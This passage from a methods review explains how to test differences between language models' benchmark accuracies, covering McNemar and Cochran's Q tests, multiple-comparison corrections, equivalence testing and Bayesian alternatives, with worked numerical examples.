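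A fixed baseline is the natural choice for a paper that proposes a new method, and Williams thinks comparing every model with one reference model usually makes sense. This takes far fewer tests than comparing all pairs, as long as the paper makes no claims about the other pairs.

The last two families also have only nine tests, but which pairs they contain depends on the scores. In the comparison with the top scorer, for example, if all ten models are equally good, luck decides which comes first and which comes last. When every pair has the same discordance rate, the first and last models differ significantly whenever any of the 45 pairs does. A paper that tests only first against last therefore reports a single test with a false positive rate of 63%. If it tests all nine rivals against the top scorer and corrects for nine tests, the family-wise error rate is still about 15%. Correcting for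 all 45 pairs brings it below 5%.

Testing only neighbors in the ranking is also a form of selection, but it usually makes false findings less likely because it picks out small gaps. With ten equally accurate models, uncorrected tests of the nine neighboring pairs would report a false difference only about 0.2% of the time. But if the ten models are five well-separated pairs of equals, the two models in each pair will be neighbors, and the chance of a false finding rises to about 23%. The error rate thus depends on the true accuracies, which are unknown. Kotawala declares two families of tests in advance, one for all pairs and one for neighboring ranks. Declaring the neighbor family in advance fixes the number of tests, but which models are compared still depends on the scores.

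Correcting for all pairs avoids the problem, because the guarantee then holds for any pairs the analyst or a reader later picks. Chandrahas reanalyzes nine models on MMLU and corrects for all 36 pairs, although the paper lists only the eight neighboring ones. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) reports seven comparisons with a base model but corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems, so that the size of the family doesn't depend on which systems do best.

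Choosing which models to include is also a selection. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied the twenty highest-scoring models on each of six benchmarks. They point out that someone running an evaluation couldn't have known in advance which twenty these would be, so they repeated the analysis on all 395 models in the data.

*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* compares two setups only if their accuracies are at least one full 95% confidence interval apart, and then corrects 25 McNemar tests for the false discovery rate. But a gap that wide implies a p-value below about 0.006, even without pairing. The correction keeps every result when all the p-values are below 5%, so it couldn't have changed anything. The strict entry rule does protect against false findings, but the 25 tests don't include the pairs that the rule left out.

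Larger studies often have several families of tests. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* corrects separately within families of 40, 17, 8, 12 and 16 tests. Each family has a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, but the chance of at least one false finding among all 93 tests could be close to 25%. Correcting separately is reasonable if the families address separate questions. The paper also gives p-values corrected only for the 28 comparisons that its researchers had specified in writing before the main experiment.

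### One overall test: Cochran's Q

Cochran's Q tests the hypothesis that all K models have the same accuracy. Let Sⱼ be the number of items that model j gets right, Rᵢ the number of models that get item i right, and T the total number of correct answers. Then

Q = (K − 1) × (K × sum of Sⱼ² − T²) / (K × T − sum of Rᵢ²).

If the models are equally accurate, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

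In the three-model example, the scores are 800, 785 and 765, so T = 2,350, and the sum of their squares is 1,841,450. The bracket in the numerator is 3 × 1,841,450 − 2,350² = 1,850. All three models are right on 687 items, two are right on 103 and one is right on 83, so the denominator is 3 × 2,350 − (9 × 687 + 4 × 103 + 83) = 372. Then Q = 2 × 1,850/372 = 9.95, which gives p = 0.007 with 2 degrees of freedom.

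The connection with McNemar's test is easier to see if we write Q in terms of b and c:

Q = (K − 1) × (sum of (b − c)² over all pairs) / (sum of (b + c) over all pairs).

For A, B and C, this is 2 × (35² + 20² + 15²)/(131 + 120 + 121), the same result as before. With two models there is only one pair and K − 1 = 1, so Q equals the McNemar statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c). Items that all models get right, or all get wrong, again have no effect on Q.

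The chi-square approximation for Q also assumes that all pairs of models have similar discordance rates. This matters when some models are closely related. In the extreme case of three equally accurate models, two of which are identical, Q is twice the McNemar statistic for comparing either of those two with the third, and the false positive rate is 8.3% instead of 5%. The pairs among A, B and C have discordance rates between 12.0% and 13.1%, so the approximation is fine for them.

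An overall test is useful when the question is about the whole group. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) records whether language models refuse the same prompts under five different cues. One Q test for each of four models in each of six languages shows whether the cue matters at all. That takes 24 tests for each set of prompts, while testing every pair of cues would take 240.

A significant Q doesn't show which models differ. For models A, B and C, it could mean that one is weaker than the others, that one is stronger, or that all three have different accuracies. With four or more models, testing every pair at 5% without a correction doesn't control the family-wise error rate, even if the pairs are tested only when Q is significant. For example, if three models are equal and a fourth is much worse, the fourth will make Q significant almost every time, and the three uncorrected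 tests among the equal models will produce at least one false finding about 12% of the time.

Mandujano Reyes recommends an overall test before any pairwise claim, followed by corrected tests of the pairs. The corrected tests already control false findings on their own, so requiring a significant overall result first can only miss real differences. Suppose ten models have the same discordance rate for every pair, with one model in the lead, one in last place and the other eight exactly in the middle. Q then equals the McNemar statistic for first against last. That value must exceed 16.9 for the overall test to be significant, but only 10.6 for the pairwise test after a correction for 45 tests. At a value of 13, the corrected pairwise test would be significant and the overall test would not.

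Q can also be significant when no pair is significant after the correction. If nine of the ten models are level and the tenth trails them all, Q is 1.8 times the McNemar statistic for any pair that includes the tenth. When that statistic is 10, it isn't significant after the correction, but Q is 18, which is significant. We can then say that the models probably aren't all equal, but we can't name a pair that differs.

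### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The raw p-values in the three-model example are 0.0022 for A against C, 0.068 for B against C and 0.173 for A against B.

Bonferroni's correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so only A and C differ. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. If each of three tests has a false positive rate of 1.67%, the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, and as Williams notes, the tests don't need to be independent. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equal models, Bonferroni's correction lowered the family-wise error rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

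Holm's procedure, from 1979, has the same guarantee and always reports at least as many differences. It works through the p-values from smallest to largest:

1. Compare the smallest with 0.05/3 = 0.0167. Since 0.0022 is smaller, A and C differ.
2. Compare the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025. Since 0.068 is larger, stop here and report no further differences.

If the second p-value had passed, the threshold for the third would have been 0.05. To see why the thresholds can be relaxed, suppose that m₀ of the m pairs are truly equal. Before the procedure reports its first false difference, it has removed only pairs that truly differ, so at least m₀ pairs remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. A false finding can therefore occur only if at least one of the m₀ equal pairs has a p-value below 0.05/m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, that happens at most 5% of the time.

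The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate. The thresholds are 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3 of 0.05, and the procedure starts with the largest p-value:

1. Compare the largest, 0.173, with 0.05. It is too large.
2. Compare 0.068 with 0.0333. It is also too large.
3. Compare 0.0022 with 0.0167. It passes, so A and C differ.

Once one p-value passes, Benjamini–Hochberg also counts all the smaller ones as significant. If the three p-values had been 0.002, 0.03 and 0.04, it would have counted all three differences as significant because 0.04 is below 0.05. Holm would have counted only the first, because 0.03 is above 0.025.

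Software usually adjusts the p-values instead of the thresholds, so that the user can compare every result with 0.05:

| Pair | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.0022 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| B against C | 0.068 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| A against B | 0.173 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

All three methods separate A from C and leave B tied with both.

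The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which is hard to verify for pairs that share models. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This divisor is about 4.4 for 45 tests. With the lower thresholds, the method is often no more lenient than Holm for the first few differences.

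In practice, the correction often changes the results for a few pairs near the threshold. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on MMLU-Pro, and 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it, with either Bonferroni or Holm. One of the three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, just missed the threshold when a mixed-effects model replaced the paired tests (p = 0.0034, with a cutoff of 0.0033). *CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design, compared eight models using exact McNemar tests with Holm's procedure, and 17 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on one metric, L0.

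Enlarging the family loses little power under Holm's procedure when most of the pairs are clearly different. In Chandrahas's comparison of nine models, the three closest pairs of neighbors are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3 70B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An unpaired normal approximation from their published accuracies gives raw p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would be significant without a correction, but they are not after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. The other 33 pairs are clearly significant, so Holm multiplies these last three p-values by only 3, 2 and 1. The multipliers would be the same if the family were only the eight neighboring pairs. Bonferroni would multiply the p-values by 36 for the full family or by 8 for the smaller one.

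The three adjusted p-values in that comparison are all 0.065. Under Holm's method, an adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it in the order, so the second and third were raised to match the first. The other five neighboring pairs all have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, apparently because a permutation test with about 10,000 random permutations can't give a p-value below 0.0001, which becomes 0.0036 when multiplied by 36. Identical adjusted p-values therefore don't mean that the evidence is equally strong.

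None of these corrections accounts for repeated testing as results come in. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equal models on 2,000 items, using exact McNemar tests in both directions for every pair, with Holm's correction. A false finding occurred in 3.3% of runs when they tested once, at a point fixed in advance, and in 30% when they tested 200 times as the results came in. Someone who stops an evaluation as soon as the ranking looks clear needs a method designed for repeated testing.

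### Gains from logic

Holm's procedure allows for any combination of the hypotheses to be true, but some combinations are impossible when the hypotheses compare pairs of models. If models A and B have equal accuracy, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Once the test has shown that A and C differ, at most one of the other two equalities can hold.

Juliet Shaffer used this in 1986 to improve on Holm's procedure. At each step, her procedure divides 0.05 by the largest number of remaining hypotheses that could all be true together. With three models, it tests the smallest p-value at 0.0167, and then both of the others at 0.05. In the three-model example, 0.068 and 0.173 are still too large, so the conclusions don't change. A p-value of 0.04 for B against C would have been significant under Shaffer's procedure but not under Holm's.

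With four models, Holm divides 0.05 by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, and Shaffer divides it by 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Once one pair is found to differ, at most three pairs can still be equal, which happens when three models are equal and the fourth is different. Shaffer's advantage is smaller on longer leaderboards. With ten models, nine can still be equal after the first difference, so Shaffer's second divisor is 36, compared with Holm's 44. The advantage also depends on which pairs are left. The three closest pairs in Chandrahas's comparison have no model in common, so all three could be equal at once and Shaffer's refinement would not help.

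For exactly three models, the shortcut of running Cochran's Q first, then testing each pair at 5% only if Q is significant, also limits the chance of a false finding to about 5%. If all three models are equal, a false finding requires a significant Q, which happens about 5% of the time. If exactly two are equal, only the test of that pair can produce a false finding, and it does so at most 5% of the time. For A, B and C, the only significant difference is again between A and C.

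García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, promoted more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of classifiers. The most thorough approach is to test complete orderings of the models and report a difference only when the tests reject every ordering without that difference. Khosravi and Huo build their rank statements this way. Counting ties, three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so a direct search is practical only for about eight models or fewer.

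### Gains from discreteness and correlation

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections can be too strict for tests on discrete data (Zhu and Guo, 2017), such as McNemar's exact test, whose p-value can take only certain values. Fagerland and colleagues showed that a single exact test already has a false positive rate well below 5%. Bonferroni adds up the thresholds of all the tests as though each test's false positive rate reached its threshold, so the combined procedure is even stricter.

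*Multiple McNemar Tests* (Westfall, Troendle and Pennello, 2010) presents a correction that uses the exact distribution of every test. It keeps the family-wise error rate within its limit whichever of the models are truly equal, and it requires no simulation.

The gain is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose three models X, Y and Z have these discordant items:

| Pair | Split | Exact p | Largest possible p-value up to 0.0215 |
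|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 9 to 1 | 0.0215 | 0.0215 |
| X against Y | 6 to 2 | 0.289 | 0.0078 (8 to 0) |
| Y against Z | 5 to 1 | 0.219 | None |

Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by three and gets 0.064, so the difference between X and Z is not significant under this correction. The correction allows for a 2.15% chance that each of the other two tests produces a p-value of 0.0215 or less, but their actual chances are smaller. X and Y have eight discordant items, so only splits of 8 to 0 and 0 to 8 give a p-value that small, and these have a combined probability of 0.78% if the models are equal. Y and Z have six discordant items, so their p-value can't be lower than 0.031. The probability that at least one of the three tests gives a p-value of 0.0215 or less is therefore at most 0.0215 + 0.0078 + 0 = 0.029, and the difference between X and Z is significant.

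This kind of correction helps most when some pairs have very few discordant items, as with small benchmarks, compressed models or scores close to 100%. In the three-model example, each pair has at least 120 discordant items, so the adjusted exact p-value for A against C would fall only from about 0.008 to 0.007. An R package from 2024, *FWER-Based Multiple Testing Procedures with Adaptation for Discrete Tests*, offers discrete versions of Bonferroni and Holm. Similar improvements exist for false discovery rate methods, and *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) lists McNemar's test among those whose distributions are known, as the method requires.

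Westfall and colleagues also developed an alternative that uses the correlation between the tests. It relies on the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed items, with some items appearing several times and others not at all. Resampling whole items keeps all the models' results on each item together, which preserves the correlation between the tests. To correct for many tests, an analyst can subtract each pair's observed gap from its resampled gaps, so that they vary around zero, and record the largest test statistic in each resample. The threshold for every pair is the value that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of the resamples.

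Accounting for the correlation between tests alone gains little on a typical leaderboard. With ten models and the same discordance rate for all pairs, it lowers the threshold for z from Bonferroni's 3.26 to 3.16, which saves about 5% of the items needed for a given power. The gain is larger when several models are near copies of one another, because their tests against a third model give almost the same result, but Bonferroni counts each as a separate test. However, the bootstrap is only approximate, and it is least reliable when there are few discordant items, which is when the exact method is most useful.

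### What the correction costs

A stricter threshold requires more items to detect the same gap. For 80% power with Bonferroni's correction, the number of items rises by a factor of 1.33 for 3 tests, 1.66 for 9, 2.14 for 45 and 2.57 for 190. This growth is slow, since going from ten models to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 but requires only a fifth more items. For A against C, the required number rises from 830 to about 1,110. The observed difference is still significant after the correction, but a benchmark of 1,000 items has slightly less than 80% power to detect a true gap of that size.

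Kotawala applied the correction to the 40 pairs from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. As before, a pair is unresolved if the benchmark has too few items to detect the observed gap with 80% power. The correction for 40 tests multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11, and the number of unresolved pairs rises from 11 to 14:

| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved, one test | Unresolved, corrected for 40 |
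|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Kotawala reports 14 for both Bonferroni and Holm, but the factor of 2.11 is only an upper limit for Holm, so the Holm count could be lower. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, every gap above 5 points remained significant.

Four of the nine neighboring pairs on MMLU-Pro were unresolved, both without a correction and with a correction for nine tests. Kotawala correctly says that these four remain unresolved under a correction for all 45 pairs, but the models in fifth and sixth place should then count as unresolved too. Detecting the gap of 1.88 points between them takes 5,786 items for a single test and about 12,400 with Bonferroni's correction for 45 tests, slightly more than the benchmark's 12,032.

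### The case against correcting

Some statisticians think researchers usually don't need these corrections. Gelman and colleagues, in a 2012 article that Williams cites, say they worry little about false positives because they rarely believe a null hypothesis is exactly true. Two different language models will almost never have exactly the same accuracy over a whole population of questions. If every pair differs at least slightly, there are no false findings of a difference, and the correction only makes real differences harder to detect.

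It is also odd that the corrected result for one pair of models depends on how many other models a paper compares. If the p-value for A against B is 0.02, the difference is significant when a paper tests only that pair. If the same paper adds eight more models, the difference may no longer be significant, although the evidence about A and B is the same.

Even if no two models are exactly equal, a test can be wrong about which one is better, and readers use significant results to decide that. When the true gap is tiny, a significant result favors the worse model almost half the time. With ten nearly equal models, uncorrected tests would produce at least one significant difference in about 63% of cases, and its direction would be little better than a guess. Bonferroni's correction limits these mistakes as well as false positives between equal models.

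Gelman and colleagues would estimate all the accuracies together in a hierarchical model rather than simply leave the p-values as they are. The model pulls extreme results toward the average, so a lucky leader looks less impressive. Williams also recommends a Bayesian analysis, but one that compares a reference model with each of the others separately and treats differences below a chosen size as negligible. This helps avoid reporting trivial differences, but without a joint model it doesn't pull in the score of a model that came first partly by luck. Williams considers a joint model across algorithms but leaves it for later work.

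The second objection is right that the evidence about A and B doesn't change when other models join the table, but the correction depends on how a reader came to notice the pair. Someone who planned to compare A with B before seeing any scores can use the uncorrected p-value, even if the paper contains other models, while someone who noticed the pair after looking through 45 of them needs the corrected one. Publishing both p-values serves both readers. On a leaderboard, where most readers have no particular pair in mind beforehand, Holm's correction for all pairs is the sounder basis for saying that two models differ.

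## What a statistical tie does and does not show

With Holm's correction, McNemar's test separates A from C but leaves B tied with both. A statistical tie is a pair of models that a stated test did not separate. Papers often call such models "comparable" or "on par", which could mean any of three things:

| Statement | What would support it | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The test detected no difference | A p-value above the threshold | True (p = 0.17) |
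| Any difference is too small to matter | A confidence interval that lies within a margin chosen in advance | Not shown for a margin of 2 points |
| The models are equally accurate | Nothing that a finite set of items can provide | Unknown, and very unlikely |

The p-value supports only the first statement, because McNemar's test on 1,000 items would miss a true 2-point gap between A and B more than half the time.

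The 95% confidence interval for A minus B runs from −0.7 to 3.7 points, so despite the tie, B may be slightly better than A, or A may lead by more than the 3.5 points that separate A from C in the results. At the upper end, B would make almost a fifth more mistakes than A. No sample can show that the difference is exactly zero, because every confidence interval has some width.

Researchers in other fields often confuse these statements. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims in abstracts about non-significant results. In 63% of them, researchers claimed there was no effect, and in only 26% did they correctly say there was no significant difference.

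Equal accuracy would not make two models interchangeable either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two models had the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 questions, compression changed 34 answers from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test correctly gives p = 1 here, although about a third of the results changed.

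### Why ties are not transitive

A can be statistically tied with B, and B with C, even when A and C differ significantly. The gaps between the models add up, since 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5 points, but the gap needed for significance is about 2.2 points for each pair. These results would contradict one another only if a tie meant that two models were equal.

These results would contradict each other only if a tie meant that two models were equally accurate. If A and C really differ, B must differ from at least one of them, but the data don't show which. B may be as accurate as A, as inaccurate as C, or somewhere in between.

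*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern among five classifiers on 54 data sets. A test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and its refinement AODE, but not between either of them and the decision-tree method J48.

It follows that no division of A, B and C into separate groups can represent all three results:

| Grouping | Result it misrepresents |
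|---|---|
| A and B above C | The tie between B and C |
| A above B and C | The tie between A and B |
| All three together | The difference between A and C |
| Each model alone | Both ties |

The only other possible grouping, A and C together without B, gets all three results wrong. A correct display has to let B belong with A and also with C, as the displays in the next section do.

Paired tests can also produce ties that don't follow the order of the scores. Suppose A's developer releases a lightly modified version, D, that scores 79.0%. Only A is right on 15 items and only D is right on 5, so the exact test gives p = 0.041. D differs significantly from A, while B, which scores half a point less than D, is tied with A. The gap between A and D is much easier to detect because A and D disagree on 20 items, while A and B disagree on 121.

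### Testing for equivalence

To show that a difference is too small to matter, an analyst first declares an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference is at least as large as this margin. The analyst needs evidence against that hypothesis to conclude that the models are similar, and such evidence is harder to get from a small benchmark.

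The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For A and B with a margin of 2 points, the observed gap is 1.5 points and its standard error is 1.10:

- To rule out a lead of 2 points or more for A, z = (2 − 1.5)/1.10 = 0.45, which gives p = 0.32.
- To rule out a lead of 2 points or more for B, z = (2 + 1.5)/1.10 = 3.18, which gives p = 0.0007.

The test shows equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. It doesn't show equivalence here because A might lead by 2 points, although B almost certainly doesn't.

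The 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion, because it runs from −0.3 to 3.3 points and equivalence would require all of it to lie between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test at the 5% level leaves out 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at about 5%, because the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once.

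Often only one direction matters. A team replacing a model with a cheaper one only needs to know that the new model isn't much worse. It can check this with a non-inferiority test, which uses just one of the two one-sided tests. If B were the cheaper replacement for A, it would fail this test with a margin of 2 points (p = 0.32).

Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived such a test for paired data. (Tango calls it an equivalence test, but it is one-sided.) If b counts the items only the new model gets right and c those only the old one gets right, the statistic is

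z = (b − c + N × margin) / standard error.

The standard error comes from the 2×2 table that best fits the data, assuming the new model is worse by exactly the margin. When the margin is zero, the standard error is √(b + c), and the test statistic is the same as McNemar's.

For A and B, Tango's method also gives z = 0.45, but it controls false positives much better than simpler formulas on small samples. Tango simulated data with 30 to 80 pairs and a margin of 10 points. At a nominal 5% level, Tango's test had false positive rates between 3.6% and 5.3%, whereas two earlier tests had rates as high as 18.7%. The method also works when two models agree on every item. In that case, the simple interval has zero width and would show equivalence on a benchmark of any size. Tango's test requires at least 133 items to show equivalence within a margin of 2 points.

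A test for degradation can't replace a non-inferiority test. If B replaced A, the one-sided exact McNemar test that Kübler and colleagues propose would detect no loss (p = 0.10), yet B fails the non-inferiority test. Conversely, on a much larger benchmark, with 100,000 items and a discordance rate of 12%, the test for degradation would usually detect a true loss of 0.3 points, even though that loss is well within a margin of 1 point.

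Two models can also differ significantly and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *NOLLI (2026)*, a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages on 900 matched items. All 12 models in the analysis passed the paired equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. McNemar's test also found a significant difference between the languages for four of them, but those gaps were at most 4.8 points.

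In most of Singh's comparisons, the data supported neither conclusion:

| Result | 1,398 older comparisons | 309 newer comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few pairs were both equivalent and significantly different. Many of the comparisons used small sets of items, such as a single subject from a larger benchmark, so the share of undecided pairs would be lower on full benchmarks.

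Testing several pairs for equivalence can also require a correction for multiple comparisons. *Response drift across frontier large language models (2026)* applied equivalence tests to all 28 pairs of the eight models in one of its tiers. No correction is necessary for the claim that all 28 pairs are equivalent if every pair has to pass. If that claim is false, at least one pair is not equivalent, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing. A correction is necessary if the paper reports whichever pairs happen to pass.

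### How many items equivalence takes

If two models are truly equal, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × discordance rate / margin².

With a discordance rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 2,570 items. The 1.28 replaces the 0.84 used in the formula for detecting a difference because either of the two one-sided tests can fail, so each can have a failure rate of only 10%.

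Singh's formula uses 0.84 and gives 1,855 items for the same case. Each one-sided test then fails 20% of the time, and both succeed only about 60% of the time. Zarathu's sample-size calculator, which is for independent groups, correctly splits the failure rate between the two tests. Singh's figure is right for a non-inferiority test, which consists of a single one-sided test. Singh also says that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more items than showing equivalence, but with the correct formula, detecting the difference takes slightly fewer, about 2,350.

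The requirement rises steeply if the models are not exactly equal. This table assumes a discordance rate of 12%, which is also the median in Singh's collection:

| Margin | Items needed if the true difference is zero | Items needed if it is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10,300 | 29,700 |
| 2 points | 2,570 | 7,400 |
| 3 points | 1,140 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 410 | 1,200 |

On 1,000 items, two models with exactly equal accuracy and this discordance rate would pass the equivalence test with a 2-point margin only 14% of the time, so A and B failing it is little evidence that they differ. If the true gap is the observed 1.5 points, showing that it is below 2 would take about 30,000 items.

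The number of items needed to detect a given margin depends more on the discordance rate than on the benchmark's difficulty. In Singh's collection, a compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 4.8% of the items in GPQA, a hard science benchmark, and on 14% in the easier MMLU. With the corrected formula, detecting a 2-point margin requires about 1,040 items on GPQA and 3,000 on MMLU.

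### Choosing the margin

An equivalence result means little without its margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts (2026)* tested ten pairs of language model designs for equivalence in average prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03.

Researchers justify their margins in several ways, not all of which suit a benchmark of right-or-wrong items. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation (2026)* uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. The paper also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the conclusions depend on the choice. But a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be far too wide for accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of the item scores is 40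 points, so the margin would be 8 points and even A and C would count as equivalent.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* sets its margin at 5 points because a gap of 30 to 48 points separates its tier of eight models from another tier. Five points is small compared with that gap, but it could still matter to someone choosing among the eight. *NOLLI* takes its 10-point margin from the tolerance it uses for its difficulty levels. That margin is reasonable for checking that the two language versions are similarly hard, but a ranking that used it would treat most leading models as equivalent.

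The best way to justify a margin is by the decision that depends on the result. Suppose B saves 0.2 cents per question compared with A, and a wrong answer costs 10 cents to fix. B is then worth using if it makes fewer than 2 additional mistakes per 100 questions, so the margin is 2 points. If a mistake cost a dollar, the margin would be 0.2 points. Readers of a public leaderboard face different costs, so no single margin suits them all, and the leaderboard should at least publish the interval.

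The margin may also depend on how accurate the models are. Williams points out that a 1-point improvement removes a fifth of the errors of a classifier with 95% accuracy but matters much less for one with 75%.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, whatever their reason for choosing it. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had a margin declared in advance. When Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, the number of claims that rested on too few items rose from one to five. Singh later withdrew this analysis because a measured difference isn't a standard that anyone had set.

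Researchers can also report the smallest margin at which the models would pass an equivalence test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* does this for a test of whether language models can report on their own computation. For A and B, that margin is 3.3 points, the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. This prevents researchers from picking a convenient margin, but readers still have to judge whether 3.3 points is small.

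### The Bayesian alternative

Many people who read a p-value want to know how probable it is that A is better than B. A Bayesian analysis gives this probability directly. It combines the results with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the test, to get a posterior distribution.

The analyst can then mark out a region of practical equivalence around zero, which plays the same role as the equivalence margin. The posterior gives the probability that the difference lies inside this region or on either side of it. Benavoli and colleagues use a region of ±1 point for classifiers and make a decision when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%. With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, the three-model example comes out like this:

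| Pair | Region | First model better by more than the region | Practically equivalent | Second model better by more than the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ±1 point | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| A and B | ±2 points | 33% | 67% | Below 1% |
| B and C | ±1 point | 82% | 18% | Below 1% |
| B and C | ±2 points | 50% | 50% | Below 1% |
| A and C | ±1 point | 99% | 1% | Below 1% |
| A and C | ±2 points | 91% | 9% | Below 1% |

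Under the 95% rule with a region of ±1 point, A counts as better than C and the other two pairs are undecided, so the verdicts are still not transitive. With a region of ±2 points, A and C are also undecided, because there is a 9% chance that A doesn't lead C by more than 2 points.

Benavoli and colleagues want machine learning researchers to abandon significance tests. They argue that the p-value is not the probability of any hypothesis, and that with enough data the test will reject equality however trivial the difference. On one set of hepatitis records, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used all 100 cross-validation results instead of 15, although the difference between the classifiers was below 1 point in both cases. They also argue that a non-significant result gives no information about whether the classifiers are equivalent.

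They compared the two approaches on ten pairs of classifiers and 54 data sets. The significance test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. The Bayesian analysis classed 74 of these (22%) as practically equivalent and left the rest undecided. However, 40 of the 74 were comparisons between J48 and a slightly modified version of it. Among the other nine pairs, the share was 12%. Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian analysis classed 142 as practically important and 6 as equivalent, and left 51 undecided.

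In a March 2026 review, Williams endorses their approach and describes a Bayesian version of McNemar's test that estimates the share of discordant items the first model answers correctly. With a uniform prior on this share, the posterior is Beta(b + 1, c + 1). For A and B, this gives a 91% probability that A is more accurate.

By default, Williams's region of practical equivalence covers shares from about 45% to 55%. For A and B, there is about a 60% probability that A's share is above this region and a 39% probability that it is inside. The region is hard to interpret as a difference in accuracy because the gap also depends on the discordance rate. A share of 55% means a gap of 1.2 points for A and B, but 3 points for a pair with a discordance rate of 30% and 0.2 points for a pair with a rate of 2%. If users care about accuracy, it makes more sense to define the region in points.

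One of Williams's examples compares a graph neural network with a large language model on sentences that mix two languages. For Danish and English, the graph network alone was right on 198 items and the language model alone on 159. McNemar's test gives p = 0.045, while the Bayesian test is inconclusive, with a 57% probability that the graph network is practically better and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent. But this is one of 11 language pairs, and McNemar's result would no longer be significant after a correction for 11 tests. The Bayesian test is conclusive only for Turkish and English, where McNemar's test gives p = 0.00067, which remains significant after the correction.

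### Priors and regions are choices too

*Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance tests against the charge that people misread them. It is a fallacy to take a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and the remedy is to explain the fallacy rather than stop using the test. Much of the Bayesian advantage comes from the region of practical equivalence, which can be used without a prior. With a flat prior, the 33% probability that A leads by more than 2 points is, apart from rounding, the equivalence test's p-value of 0.32. Benavoli and colleagues note that one choice of prior makes their test numerically identical to the ordinary one, though they insist that the interpretation is different.

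The region is as much a matter of judgment as the equivalence margin. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling (2016)* acknowledges that it has no uniquely correct limits. The 95% rule is also a convention, but Benavoli and colleagues show that it follows if the loss from a wrong verdict is 20 times the loss from no verdict. If the loss were only four times as large, a 75% threshold would be enough.

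The prior matters less when there is a lot of data. When Benavoli and colleagues moved the prior of one of their tests to its extremes, the probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes stayed between 89% and 90%. But with 1,000 items and a small gap, the conclusion can depend on the prior. With a flat prior, the probability that A and B are within 2 points of each other is 67%. With a normal prior centered on zero, it is 81% if the standard deviation is 2 points and 96% if it is 1 point. Someone who strongly expected a small gap would therefore declare A and B equivalent on the same data.

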